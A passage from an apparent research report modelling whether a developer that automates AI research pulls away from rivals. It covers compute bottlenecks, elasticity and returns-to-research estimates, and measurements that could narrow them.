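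The peak depends more on the length of the head start than on λ and r. With λ = 0.6 and r still 1.2, the ratio peaks at 3.2 and falls to 1.5 after two years. Davidson and Houlden's middle values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, give a peak of 3.7 and a ratio of 1.9 after two years. Higher returns to research make the gap fade more slowly because progress slows down less. With the table's inputs, a three-month head start gives a peak of 2.7 and a twelve-month head start gives a peak of 8.9.

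A compute advantage adds to the effect of the head start at first and keeps the gap open after that effect fades. If the leader also has twice the compute, the ratio peaks at 8.9, is about 3.0 two years after the leader automates, and settles at 2.3, compared with 1 if compute is equal.

These results depend heavily on the ceiling, which disappears at σ = 1. A 900-fold jump in labour then multiplies research effort by 30. With equal compute, r = 1.2 and λ = 1, the ratio peaks at about 270 before falling to 2.3 after two years. If researchers duplicate one another's work and λ is 0.6, the peak is about 21. In each of these cases the gap is bounded and eventually shrinks towards 1, but a leader that is 270 times ahead for a few weeks may not need the gap to last. The search for a threshold in σ is meant to find where, between σ = 0.71 and σ = 1, the peak becomes dangerous.

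### When the gap keeps growing

Now let σ be well above 1, so that AI labour can do the work of compute and s is close to 1. Keep r at 1.2, λ at 1 and the initial speed-up at 5.7, so that only the feedback differs from the worked example. Then θ is negative and the solution becomes

$$A^{-1/6} = 1 - 1.04\,t$$

After six months, the leader's software level is 80 instead of 4.6. The right-hand side reaches zero after about eleven and a half months, at which point A would be infinite, so something has to stop the growth before then.

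A limit on how far software can improve is one thing that could close the gap. If software can improve a millionfold after automation, the low end of Forethought's range, the leader reaches the limit a little over ten months after automating. The follower, which automated six months later, has by then improved its software 18-fold, so the ratio between them is more than 50,000. If the limit is abrupt and the same for both developers, the follower reaches it six months after the leader and the ratio falls back to 1. Such a limit would therefore eventually close even a gap this large, provided nobody uses the follower's disadvantage against it during the half year it spends far behind.

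The wall is a crude simplification, since the returns to research would probably decline on the way to it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, models that decline by making research harder as capability approaches a fixed frontier. As long as the gain from feedback stays finite, the growing difficulty overtakes it near the frontier, and progress stops amplifying itself. Burtsev adds that a new research paradigm could move the frontier outward and start another burst of progress, which would give the leader another chance to pull away.

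The time needed to build each new system also slows the leader, which must design, train and test a system before that system can help build the next. Ord calls the length of one trip around this feedback loop the generation time. If it has a minimum, only so many rounds can fit into a year. Ord proves that capability cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, and he thinks a minimum is very likely. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and he treats that as the normal outcome when gains compound strongly.

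If every round takes the same amount of time, the leader stays a fixed number of rounds ahead. With two-month rounds, for example, a six-month head start keeps the leader three rounds ahead. The ratio between the two developers can still grow at every round if later rounds bring larger multiples, but it stays finite at every date. Ord also warns that self-improvement would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. That warning fits the case where s × r is above 1. With equal compute and σ well below 1, the gap also widens, but only until the follower automates.

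In Burtsev's model, long development cycles slow the widening of the gap. He finds that a small lead cannot grow by more than a fixed factor per cycle, which he calls the reproduction number, however much research a laboratory does within the cycle. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so the factor multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between the two developers' capabilities. If the factor is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a ratio of 1.7 would become at most about 2.2 after one cycle and 3.3 after two. This calculation applies a result about small leads to a larger one, but it suggests that the speed of the cycle could matter as much as the strength of the feedback.

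### Older models of the race

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a simple model of a system that improves itself. Its intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to it divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the next improvement is. If the system supplies all the effort itself and recalcitrance is constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, and the ratio between a leader's intelligence and a follower's stays the same. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the system improves by the same amount each year and the ratio shrinks. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, the ratio grows.

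This version does not model hardware separately. Suppose instead that a project's intelligence is $H^{p}S^{q}$, where H is the hardware it buys on the open market and S is the algorithms it develops and keeps secret. The project divides its effort between earning money for hardware and improving its algorithms. Growth is exponential if p + q equals 1, explosive if p + q is above 1, and slower than exponential if p + q is below 1. Intelligence grows fastest when the project puts a share q/(p + q) of its effort into algorithms, whatever hardware costs.

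This result depends heavily on projects keeping their algorithms secret. If projects sell or license their algorithms, anyone with enough money can assemble a system as good as the best one, and no project keeps a lead through its software. In the model, a project's hardware also depends on what it can earn, so the leader's compute is no longer fixed. With both inputs private and p + q below 1, two projects that face the same prices would still converge after one gets a head start. The sum p + q has roughly the same role as s × r in the equations above, although the two are not the same quantity.

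The literature on polarity, which asks whether one AI system or several will shape the future, mostly leaves out growth and measures time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define takeoff as the period from when a system comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. Only then can it start preparing. They assume that takeoff takes both systems equally long, so it cancels out when they compare when each will finish preparing. The speed of takeoff then affects who wins only if it changes the lag between the systems or the time each needs to prepare.

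If two developers have equal compute, the equations give them equally long takeoffs, because the follower repeats the leader's path. But if the leader has twice the compute, λ is 1 and compute is fixed, a takeoff that takes the leader one year takes the follower two. A six-month lag at the start then grows to eighteen months by the end, and a faster takeoff for both would shorten that final lag. Takeoff speed therefore affects the gap when the follower has fewer chips, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's cancellation is safest when applied to rivals with similar compute.

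*Recursive Criticality* includes a scenario in which three laboratories work in secret and share few improvements. Feedback in the leading laboratory is exactly strong enough for its gains to reproduce, while feedback in the other two is weaker. The three laboratories' capabilities diverge gradually over several development cycles. The leader reaches Burtsev's threshold for artificial general intelligence after about 10 years and his threshold for superintelligence about 6 years later. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate mechanisms and says that several of the inputs have no direct estimates. The dates are therefore not useful as forecasts, but the scenario shows that unequal feedback can separate laboratories without a sudden break.

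### What changes when compute grows for everyone

Recent models of how to slow AI development assume that compute grows, and they often find that a late developer trails by a fixed number of months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. In this model, a laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to get from the first system to the second. A laboratory's research speed depends on how capable its AI models are and on the square root of its research compute, which doubles every six months for every laboratory.

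Suppose a laboratory begins this period a year late. Its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so it can repeat the original path with an eighth of its compute where the on-time laboratory used half, reaching every milestone exactly twelve months late. Gan calls this the replay identity and uses it for a regulated laboratory that spends the first year on safety research. The same equation also describes a race. At any given date, the late laboratory uses a quarter as much research compute as the on-time one, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's research compute can stay one year behind indefinitely.

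In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan reaches the same result from the follower's side. To hold a six-month lag, a follower that gets no ideas from the leader needs the compute the leader had six months ago, which is half of what the leader has today.

The equations of this section agree with him. If compute grows at a constant rate n for both developers and s × r is below 1, software grows at the rate rn/(1 − sr) in the long run. Dividing the logarithm of the long-run capability ratio by that rate gives the lag, and r and s cancel out:

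$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln k}{n}$$

The lag is the time that compute takes to grow by a factor of k, whatever the value of σ. If compute doubles every six months and k = 2, the follower settles six months behind. At r = 1.2 and σ below 1, software grows 5.3-fold a year, so a six-month lag gives a ratio of 2.3. The ratio is the same with fixed compute, but the lag then widens forever instead of settling. Gan's papers contain the replay identity and the half-compute result, while the general formula for the lag follows from the growth equation.

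When research compute is growing, a follower with as much compute as the leader makes up a late start faster. Gan's equations imply that a follower that starts six months late, but has the same research compute as the leader at every date, finishes 2.4 months late, because it does the early research with more compute than the leader had at that stage. Gan calculates that, for the same reason, such a follower would need only 4.4 months to catch up with a leader that halted when six months ahead.

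A compute disadvantage takes time to have its full effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that a laboratory that halves its research compute from the start of the period finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. Its lag at that point is 4.1 months and still growing toward six months.

A fixed lag in time becomes a larger gap in capability as the period goes on, because research with the same compute runs ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. On Gan's scale, where the period runs from 0 to 1, a follower that stays six months behind is 0.06 behind when the leader starts and about 0.71 behind when the leader finishes. The follower with equal compute will finish 2.4 months late, but it has reached only about 0.52 when the leader finishes. These figures come from Gan's formulas and depend on his illustrative inputs.

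In some analyses, the gap shrinks even though the leader's compute grows faster. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) recalls its authors' argument that the capability gap could shrink between AI models trained with exponentially growing spending on compute and "meek" models trained with constant spending. The meek models' effective compute also grows, though more slowly, because chips and algorithms improve.

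This is consistent with the long-run ratio because the two results concern different questions. The meek models get improvements in algorithms without discovering them, whereas the follower in the equations above must find every improvement itself. Capability for the meek models also means performance on a measure such as prediction error. If each doubling of effective compute reduces the error by less than the previous one, the ratio of effective compute can grow while the difference in performance shrinks.

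## Estimating how well AI labour can replace research compute

The speed ceiling assumes that the leader's compute is fixed, but better software may let the same chips run more experiments. An experiment is a computer run that tests whether a software change helps, usually by training a model with that one change. An estimate of σ means little unless researchers have decided whether the scarce input is chips, experiments, or experiments at the scale of the largest models.

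### Chips, experiments and very large experiments

Research effort R combines cognitive labour L with a scarce input X. The table compares three versions of X for a developer with a fixed stock of chips and σ below 1. T is training compute, the computing power used to train the largest models, and x measures how much researchers can learn from smaller runs.

| Scarce input | X | Effect of better software on X | When progress accelerates in the long run |
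|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | K | None | Never, while ideas get harder to find |
| Experiments that get cheaper as software improves | A × K | X grows in step with A | When r is above 1 |
| Experiments at the scale of the largest models | xK/T | None, if T and x stay fixed | Never, while ideas get harder to find |

If the compute needed per experiment halves each time software efficiency A doubles, each doubling of A doubles both the number of experiments and the AI labour that the chips supply. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, because neither input becomes scarcer relative to the other. The growth rate of A is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, as it was before compute entered the model, so progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. Compute still limits research effort on the day of automation. At σ = 0.71, a 900-fold jump in labour initially raises research effort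 by a factor of only 4.8, but the limit then rises with every improvement in software.

The compute needed per experiment may also fall more slowly than the compute needed for AI labour. Suppose the number of experiments grows as $A^{\psi}$, with ψ (psi) between 0 and 1. When σ is below 1, the slower-growing input limits progress in the long run, so progress accelerates only if ψ × r is above 1. ψ then replaces s in the formula for the long-run gap. At r = 1.2, a leader with twice the follower's compute ends up 2.3 times ahead if ψ is 0 and 8 times ahead if ψ is 0.5. If ψ is 1, its lead grows without limit.

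In the version with very large experiments, a leader with twice the chips that also trains models twice as large can run no more of these experiments than the follower can, so its research is no faster. The leader could instead stop scaling up and, as software improved, train models of the same capability with less and less compute. T would then fall, and each experiment would need less compute.

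In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give reasons to expect that experiments will need little compute. If better algorithms let a laptop train a model the size of GPT-3 (a 2020 language model), every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. They also point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. That is good evidence that x is large. However, a large but constant x raises the number of experiments only once, so x would have to keep rising to keep relieving the bottleneck. OpenAI was also predicting how one design would behave as it grew, and choosing between two designs is harder if their ranking changes with scale.

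### What four developers bought as chips got cheaper

The only direct estimates of σ for AI research come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Its authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, collected data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Since σ describes how a firm's mix of inputs responds to relative prices, Whitfill and Wu could read it from how much compute per employee the laboratories bought, assuming that each one chose the cheapest mix:

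$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

H is the number of staff, w is their average pay and p is the price of compute. σ is the slope of the line fitted to the data. Each laboratory has its own constant, which removes differences between laboratories that don't change over time.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58 when they treated raw compute as the scarce input. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6% when compute became 1% cheaper relative to labour, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they switched to experiments at the scale of the largest models, by adding training compute to the equation, σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra thinking without extra experiments adds nothing. The two results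 differ because the largest models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even as each calculation became cheaper.

They then repeated both estimates under other assumptions. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which show how far an estimate is likely to be off. All but the last row allow for errors in the data as well as for chance.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with the largest experiments |
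|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Better research tools could raise both pay and compute per researcher, which would look like substitution under this method. The last row addresses this by using local wages for skilled workers, which affect what a laboratory pays but probably don't affect how its research works.

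Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. But changing only how they calculated compute prices lowered σ to 0.89, while their other estimates for raw compute are above 1. The practical difference from 1 is small, since at a = 0.5 a σ of 0.89 gives a speed ceiling of over 300. The result matters more as a warning about the data, because the estimates of σ rely on variation in prices. For the largest experiments, adding two standard errors to the estimate of −0.10 gives a σ of about 0.74 and a ceiling of about 7, so if that version is right, compute is a tight bottleneck even on an optimistic reading.

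The data on research compute are the weakest. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. This assumes that the number of very large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate for those experiments could be badly wrong as a result. Because research compute is fixed at a third of training compute, training compute also appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out. The estimate then depends only on whether laboratories with the same training compute had fewer staff when staff were relatively expensive. A σ near 0 means that they did not, but this could equally be because laboratories in a boom hire as fast as they can whatever the wage.

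The one-third figure is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. That puts the ratio of experiments to training at nine to one instead of one to three, though the two sources may draw the line between them differently. An error of constant size would not affect σ, because the constant in the equation would absorb it, but a ratio that changed over the decade would affect σ.

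Whitfill and Wu had to guess at other inputs too. The staff numbers don't separate researchers from sales or operations staff. Reliable pay data exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, so they filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also guessed which chips each laboratory used in each year.

The version with raw compute leaves out software as well. If better software makes each chip do more research, laboratories respond to the price of effective compute, which has fallen faster than the price of chips. The equation then becomes

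$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p} + (\sigma-1)\ln A + \text{constant}$$

If ln A rose b times as fast as ln(w/p), an estimate of 2.58 from the original equation corresponds to a true σ of (2.58 + b)/(1 + b), which is 1.5 at b = 2. The same correction moves the estimate of 0.89 to 0.96. The correction always moves σ towards 1 but not past it. The largest experiments need no correction, because better software raises the effective amount of research compute and training compute by the same proportion, so A cancels.

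Adding training compute to the equation changed σ a great deal, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This is a reason to use the largest experiments as the input instead. It isn't conclusive, because an extra variable can make an estimate worse when both equations are wrong, and Whitfill and Wu consider the data for raw compute somewhat better. The data cover only four laboratories, so the estimates are compatible with almost any σ that participants in the debate have proposed. The estimates also describe only human researchers.

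### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Another way to judge the bottleneck is to look at which past discoveries needed a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much less compute the newer version needed to reach the same score. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as one built on the older LSTM design, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

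Most of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied model size. One large gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A modern Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target score, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. At the compute levels developers used in 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. The other large gain came from a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, which also matters more in larger models. Extrapolated to 2023, these two changes account for 88% of the progress the study could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Everything else in the study multiplied efficiency by only about 2.6.

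The study's largest models had about 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the models of 2023, so the 88% figure relies on a long extrapolation. The study also measured only how well models predict text. Earlier studies had mostly found that a design change shifts the curve relating compute to performance without changing its slope. If the new result holds, some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress came from a few good ideas yielding larger gains as developers ran them on more chips. A leading developer with a fixed number of chips could not count on that part continuing.

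Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller test. His team added three improvements that work at any scale to a version of GPT-2 reduced to 165 million parameters, and together they gave a 3.5-fold gain. He compared this with published gains of 10 to 50 times from the Transformer at large scale, and estimated that perhaps 99% of the historical gain came from advances that depend on large compute. The test measured only text prediction, and it left out training after pretraining and methods that improve answers while a model runs.

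Josephson reports Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though runs at the largest scale have become rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal effects that would have stayed hidden a few years ago.

The two studies are less consistent than they seem. Josephson counts an advance as independent of compute if its benefits appear at small scale and continue or grow as scale increases. Gundlach and colleagues found that even in tiny models, the modern Transformer needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. Later refinements account for part of that saving, but the Transformer probably still counts as independent of compute by Josephson's definition, which would greatly reduce his 99% figure. A laboratory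 with few chips could have discovered that the Transformer was better, but could not have obtained the 77-fold gain.

Discovering an algorithm and profiting from it are therefore separate bottlenecks. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues take from this work, pretraining efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. For discovery, these estimates imply a ψ of roughly 0.44 if experiments are small and AI labour improves at the faster rate. In that case, r would have to exceed 2.3 for progress to accelerate when σ is below 1.

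For profiting from a discovery, the same authors give a limiting case. Let C be capability, and suppose that

$$C = \min(A,\,T) \times T$$

While the developer's software level A is below its training compute T, better software raises capability in proportion. Once A passes T, the developer has better algorithms than its training compute can use, and capability stays at T². For example, a developer with 10 units of training compute can raise its capability from 10 to 100 by improving its software from 1 to 10. Further research then adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

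A leader with 20 units of training compute reaches a capability of at most 400, so its twofold advantage in compute becomes a fourfold advantage in capability. A tenfold advantage becomes a hundredfold one. With equal training compute, the gap closes whatever σ and r are, because the follower eventually reaches the same limit. The leader's capability advantage can exceed the square of its compute advantage until the follower's software catches up with the follower's compute. If the follower's software level is still 5, its capability is 50, and a leader at 400 is eight times ahead.

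Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the limit might not hold. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and a laboratory short of compute would have had little reason to look for algorithms it could neither test nor use. A leader with a lasting shortage of chips might direct its AI researchers to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Forethought gives a reason to doubt that this would help much. Each new scale of compute may have made a new set of discoveries easy, and with a fixed number of chips no new set would appear, so the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise faster than in the past.

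### What past progress implies about r

If σ is at least 1, or if the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as software improves, whether the leader pulls away depends on the returns to research, r. Researchers estimate r by counting how many times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The value of r is 0.63 if each doubling of efficiency needs three times as much research as the one before, and 1.7 if it needs 1.5 times as much.

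Forethought collected estimates that Epoch AI made in this way, with the number of researchers standing in for research effort:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

The 90% range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raised this by as much as a factor of two to account for improvements made after the main training and for software that runs faster, and by perhaps another factor of two for abilities that efficiency figures miss, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware, since compute was also growing when the historical gains were made. The size of that reduction is a judgement, and the resulting range straddles the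 threshold of 1.

The cut to r can also be calculated instead of guessed. Cunningham and colleagues show that, when software progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. The growth rate of research effort is the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending. They cite estimates that AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. If staff grew 2.5-fold and a third of spending went to salaries and the rest to compute, research effort tripled each year. If σ is 1, r has to be multiplied by labour's share of spending, here one third, before it is compared with 1.

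| Yearly growth in software level | r | r × labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining at small scale) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold (pretraining in general) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold (the whole development process) | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Every value in the last column is below 1, whereas Forethought's simulation used a middle value of 1.2 for the same quantity. The difference comes mostly from labour's share. A share of one third may be too low for an automated laboratory, because the model counts the chips that run AI researchers as labour. With a share of one half, the tenfold estimate would just pass the threshold. Research effort may also have grown more slowly than the laboratory figures suggest, because developers borrow from academic research, whose inputs probably grew more slowly. Slower growth in effort would raise r.

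The rate of software progress matters more than any of these adjustments. In Tadepalli's calibration, which leaves out compute for experiments and so corresponds to r before the cut, the return on efficiency has a central value of 1.07 and a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

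### Putting current AI systems into the equation

These estimates describe a laboratory that has already automated its research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is already enough for acceleration, and their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The middle term is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and the last is the percentage by which capability rises when software improves by 1%. They define capability as e raised to the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each index point is the same proportional gain. They set r to 1 and the last term to 6.5, the number of index points gained from 2.7 times as much training compute. The middle term must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which is the threshold of 15% more research effort per index point.

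Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. The estimate of the observed gain, about 9% per point, comes from spreading the engineers' reported fourfold speed-up over 16 points (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087).

The shortfall depends heavily on r. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7% a point, below the observed 9%. If software improves only 1.5-fold, the threshold is above 40%. The 9% is an average since February 2025, and the gains seem to have come late. If the fourfold speed-up came entirely from the last nine of the 16 points, the gain over those nine would have been 15% a point.

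Another correction goes the other way, because a fourfold speed-up for engineers raises research effort less than fourfold, since experiments still need compute. If labour makes up a third of research spending and σ is 1, quadrupling labour raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. With σ below 1, the gain would be smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the middle term from spending. They cite work implying that a gain of one index point is worth as much as having 15% to 30% more copies of the AI system. If those copies account for a share S of research spending, one point adds between 0.15 × S and 0.30 × S to research effort. To reach the threshold, S would have to be about half the budget at the 30% estimate, or all of it at the 15% estimate. Nobody outside the laboratories knows S. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to AI coding rose a hundredfold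 in six months, so it was at most 1% at the start and could now be anywhere up to 100%.

The value of 6.5 is also weak, since it holds only if better software raises the index as much as extra compute does. If past algorithms helped mostly at large scale, better software on fixed chips would raise capability by less, and the threshold would be higher than 15%. In the limiting case above, the last term falls to zero once A passes T, and no gain in research productivity would be enough. The calculation also leaves out the revenue that better systems bring in, which the same paper models separately. Given these uncertainties, the gap between 9% and 15% is too small to conclude that acceleration is far off.

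### Measurements that would narrow the range

The cleanest way to estimate σ would be for a laboratory to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment and acknowledge that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of staff. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

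The survey would estimate λ and the weight a well, but σ poorly. Suppose that doubling both inputs would speed up progress by 50%, and that a is 0.5. Doubling the researchers alone would then speed it up by 22% if σ is 1 and by 21% if σ is 0.71, a difference too small for any manager to report. The speedups would be 96% and 69% with ten times the researchers, and 285% and 122% with a hundred times. Estimating σ therefore requires questions and experiments that involve very large increases in labour, which only AI systems can supply at a reasonable cost.

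In a small experiment, METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Interviews with contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests that adding more of today's AI labour brings quickly diminishing returns, at least on this narrow task, though the progress curve comes from a single run. The budget covered compute as well as AI labour, so the result doesn't show which of them limited progress.

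Laboratories could also publish how they divide research spending among staff, chips that run AI researchers and chips that run experiments, and how that division changes. When AI makes cognitive labour cheaper, the share of spending that goes to experiments rises if σ is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1. OpenAI's figure for coding can't be used to tell which is the case, because it doesn't separate growth that replaced salaries from growth that replaced experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would improve the estimate of r. They also ask for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would show how much of the leader's software progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips.

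## Adding data, human judgement and physical testing as further limits

Besides computing power and thinking, research needs data to train on, people who can tell which problems are worth solving and, for anything that works outside a computer, time for physical testing. If these inputs are complements, a shortage of one can cancel the benefit of a large surplus of the others. The leader's extra chips may then matter less than which developer has the scarce input.

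### The scarcest input sets the pace

The CES formula extends to any number of inputs:

$$R = \left[a_1X_1^{\rho} + a_2X_2^{\rho} + \dots + a_nX_n^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The weights sum to 1, and every input equals 1 today. When σ is below 1 and every input except $X_1$ grows without limit, the other terms vanish as before and R tends to $a_1^{1/\rho}X_1$. Research effort then grows only as fast as $X_1$, and the software level grows at r times that rate. The speed ceiling for compute is the case where $X_1$ is a fixed stock of chips.

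Growth economists call such an input a weak link. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea to the whole US economy, building on Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017). In its model, machines take over one task after another, and the tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the other 5%.

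The two economists also simulated future growth. If machines improve as fast as they have in American private business, income per person in 2060 would be only 13% above the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes would become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously economists take weak links.

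However, a small weak link may take a long time to matter. The table gives the maximum speed when some inputs stay fixed and all the others become unlimited.

| Combined weight of the fixed inputs | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.71 | Ceiling at σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6 |

At σ = 0.71, if the only fixed input has a weight of 0.1, research effort could rise to 316 times today's level, so that input would hardly slow the leader during a six-month head start. It matters more if compute is also fixed. If compute has a weight of 0.5, adding fixed data with a weight of 0.1 lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 3.6 times today's research effort.

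When an input other than compute is scarce, the long-run gap between two developers depends on q, the leader's stock of that input divided by the follower's. The capability ratio is then $q^r$, by the same argument that gave $k^r$ for scarce compute. At r = 1.2, a leader with twice the follower's stock again ends up 2.3 times as capable. If both draw on the same stock, q is 1 and the gap closes once everything else is plentiful, even if the leader has ten times the chips. If the follower has twice the leader's stock, it eventually overtakes the leader.

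If compute and data are both fixed, the result lies in between. With σ at 0.71 and weights of 0.5 on compute and 0.1 on data, a leader with twice the chips but the same data gets about 1.8 times the follower's research effort, and the long-run ratio falls from 2.3 to 2.0.

### Growth spurts

Software can contain weak links of its own. They cause the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which training needs two processes whose compute costs add up:

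$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

$A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI improves only $A_2$. Suppose the second process initially takes 90 of every 100 units of compute and the first takes 10. If AI makes the second process three times as efficient, it takes 30 units, the total falls to 40, and overall efficiency, $A$, rises 2.5-fold. If AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, the total falls to 10.9 units and $A$ rises 9.2-fold. $A$ can never rise more than tenfold while $A_1$ stays the same, because the first process still takes 10 units.

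Progress stops accelerating well before that limit. If λ is 1, AI labour grows in step with A and compute is not scarce, progress accelerates only while the process AI can improve takes more than a share (1 + β)/2 of the compute. At r = 2 that share is 75%, so a spurt that starts with the process taking 90% of the compute stops accelerating when A has risen 2.5-fold. At r = 1.2 the share is 92%, so a spurt that starts at 90% never accelerates.

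Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect less help with designing new model architectures, where checking takes many resources.

A spurt widens the gap only temporarily. In the example, a leader that starts 1.7 times ahead could be up to 17 times ahead if it finished its spurt before the follower began. Once the follower has had the same spurt, the ratio between them returns to their ratio in $A_1$. If the leader's AI later learns to improve that process too, the gap widens again, so a leader could pull away and be caught several times.

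### Does a shortage of data slow progress or stop it?

Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most new algorithms let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage unlikely. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, the leader's AI researchers could not repeat past gains by working on algorithms alone.

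Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping its acceleration. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human expertise. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Davidson accepts that once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any person could, which takes much more thinking per example.

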